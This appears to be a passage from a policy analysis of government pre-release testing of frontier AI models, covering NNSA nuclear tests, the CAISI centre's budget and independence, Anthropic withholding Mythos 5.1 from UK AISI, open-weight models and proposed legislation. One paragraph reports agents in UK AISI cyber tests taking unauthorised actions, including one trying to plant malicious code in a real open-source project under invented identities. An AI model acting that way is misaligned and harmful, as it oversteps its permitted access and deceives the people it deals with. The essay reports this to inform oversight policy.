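During the dispute, US intelligence agencies and Anthropic used Mythos to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems, and Judge Lin noted in August that the government was discussing further work with the model "in an array of sensitive contexts". But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June. If one spy agency could work with Anthropic and lose access to its newest model in the same month, its experience is a poor guide to what happened at the NNSA.

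Anthropic's system cards offer a clue about what happens when government access is withdrawn or weakened. The Opus 4.6 card still mentioned the NNSA, but the published summaries of several later cards name no nuclear tests. Neither does the contents list of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Nuclear results may have disappeared from the summaries because Anthropic changed its thresholds at about the same time as the dispute. Unlike the old thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 do not require a formal decision on nuclear risks, so the results could be missing even if the NNSA was still testing every model. Their absence therefore does not establish that the dispute ended the tests.

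The joint work on the classifier may also have been completed before the dispute. Anthropic lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the Energy Department in an undated announcement of a multi-year partnership with the department, which probably predates the February order. The NNSA's red teaming could have continued after the classifier project ended.

None of this shows whether the NNSA has tested a Claude model since February 2026. Anthropic or the agency could resolve the question by publishing the date of the latest test.

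A developer that loses its nuclear tester could still compare new models with the last one the government examined. Suppose the NNSA had found no serious problem with a model that scored 75 per cent on a set of unclassified nuclear questions. If the next model scored 76 per cent, that finding would probably still apply, but if it scored 95 per cent, the developer would know it needed a new test. However, a model could improve at a secret step in building a weapon without improving at the public questions, so a small change in the score is only moderately reassuring.

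### Testing without a dependable result

Government tests can also become less useful even if they continue. On Friday 12 June, officials cited an unspecified national security threat and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the newly released Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department's letter imposing controls arrived that afternoon. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, reports a source's claim that Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government and had approval to deploy Fable.

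The claim comes from one unnamed person who seems to have been close to the company. If it is right, either other officials overruled the testers or the testers missed something, and Anthropic could not tell which without knowing what the threat was. By 1 July the department was preparing to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

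Developers accept the burden of pre-deployment testing partly because they expect to be able to release a model that passes. An episode like this makes passing less valuable to them. It may still lead them to cooperate, but out of fear of what the government might do if they refuse. A developer in that position has an incentive to give testers what they ask for, but little incentive to disclose weaknesses the testers have not found.

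### CAISSI's money and independence

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives $10 million a year. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing or laboratory work. The centre's task force lets it borrow experts from other agencies, but it still needs its own staff to arrange the tests, negotiate with developers and keep up with new models.

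The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that a new director lost the job within days in April and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now the centre's acting director. A company has to trust the people to whom it gives an unprotected model, which is harder when it doesn't know who will be in charge by the end of the test.

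Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politics could influence decisions on matters such as biological weapons, and that officials could tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion.

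Others think being closer to the president could help the centre. It might become more prominent and get more money, which OpenAI has also asked policymakers to provide. Several agencies now compete to control AI policy, and a small office with no permanent head is unlikely to win without a powerful ally.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different situations. White House support would help most when the centre needs money or an introduction to a reluctant agency, while independence matters when a test produces an unwelcome result. For example, testers might find dangerous uplift from a leading American model a week before a launch the president has praised. The Associated Press describes no case of anyone altering a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.

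A permanent director with a fixed term and a duty to publish would reduce the danger without cutting the centre off from the White House. Developers would benefit too, because a confidential result is useful to them only if it matches what the testers found.

Private evaluators could take over part of the centre's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms to do this, though the two companies can limit what those firms see and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role would then be left for government testers. For chemical and biological weapons, they could still provide access to defence chemists and intelligence analysts through the centre's task force.

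### Why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute

A developer can also withdraw access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side said the relationship had ended.

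Ticong's account includes no explanation from Anthropic. Ticong writes that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic was trying to widen access. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, after a review by the US government, and the British institute still tested it.

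An incident a few weeks earlier may have contributed. During cyber tests at UK AISI, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

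That pause could explain a delay to the cyber tests. It explains less well why British biologists were kept away from the model, since they could have questioned it without giving it internet access.

OpenAI also received the White House's request that American testers see new models first, and it still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra, so the request alone does not explain Anthropic's decision. Anthropic may have had more reason to avoid annoying the administration while its case was before the appeals court. This is speculation, and the reason may have been simpler, such as lack of time.

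The break in UK AISI's testing lasted for one release and ended when it tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 in November. But the timing was bad, because the outside reviewers wanted an independent check on Anthropic's CB-2 judgement and UK AISI would have been an obvious choice to do it.

### Developers abroad and open-weight models

Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offers the company's classifier method to "any AI developer", a phrase that does not exclude foreign developers.

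A foreign developer could have its model tested without learning any American secrets, by handing over the weights and receiving the kind of high-level metrics that Anthropic got. But it would have to trust another country's weapons agency with its most valuable property. A Chinese company would almost certainly refuse, and its government might forbid it to accept. A French company might prefer to ask its own government, which has designed nuclear weapons and employs people who could judge the model's answers.

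Countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons laboratories. Their governments' nuclear physicists and safety inspectors could test for risks to power stations or from stolen radioactive material, but developers there would depend on an ally to test for weapons-design risks. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others acquire them, so the ally would have to keep the questions and answers secret. Its verdict would be even harder to check than the NNSA's verdict on Claude, because the developer's own government couldn't check it either.

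A ban on dealing with a developer, or the developer's refusal to cooperate, need not stop the NNSA from testing an open-weight model. Once the developer publishes the weights, the NNSA can download them and run the model in its own secret cloud without asking anyone. It can also remove the model's safeguards, as a capable misuser would.

If the government tests an open model only after its release, the developer can do little about a bad result. It can publish a safer version, but neither it nor the government can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. After a late test of a closed model, such as the NNSA's first test of Claude, the developer can still add a filter.

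Developers who publish their weights therefore need even more to test models before release, while they can still change the training or keep the weights private. They can run unclassified question sets, ask a government for help, and remove sensitive material from the training data, though a capable model might work out what is missing.

### Putting the tests into law

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to create an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part before deploying them. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In November 2026 the Associated Press still described the industry as one that the government largely trusts to police itself.

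A legal duty to test every leading model would make it harder for a president to exclude one company because of an unrelated quarrel. It would also stop a developer from leaving a release out of testing, as Anthropic did with UK AISI. The Energy Department is a sensible place for nuclear tests because it already has the specialists, the clearances and a cloud for Restricted Data. The choice is less obvious for chemical and biological weapons because other departments have much of the expertise.

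A law requiring the tests would not by itself provide the money or people to run them. If Congress funded too few testers, the programme would delay releases without examining the models properly. Compulsory testing would also give officials more power over companies, and a developer that could not lawfully see why its model had failed would need some way to appeal. A panel of reviewers with security clearances could hear these appeals, if Congress could find enough cleared people outside the programme.
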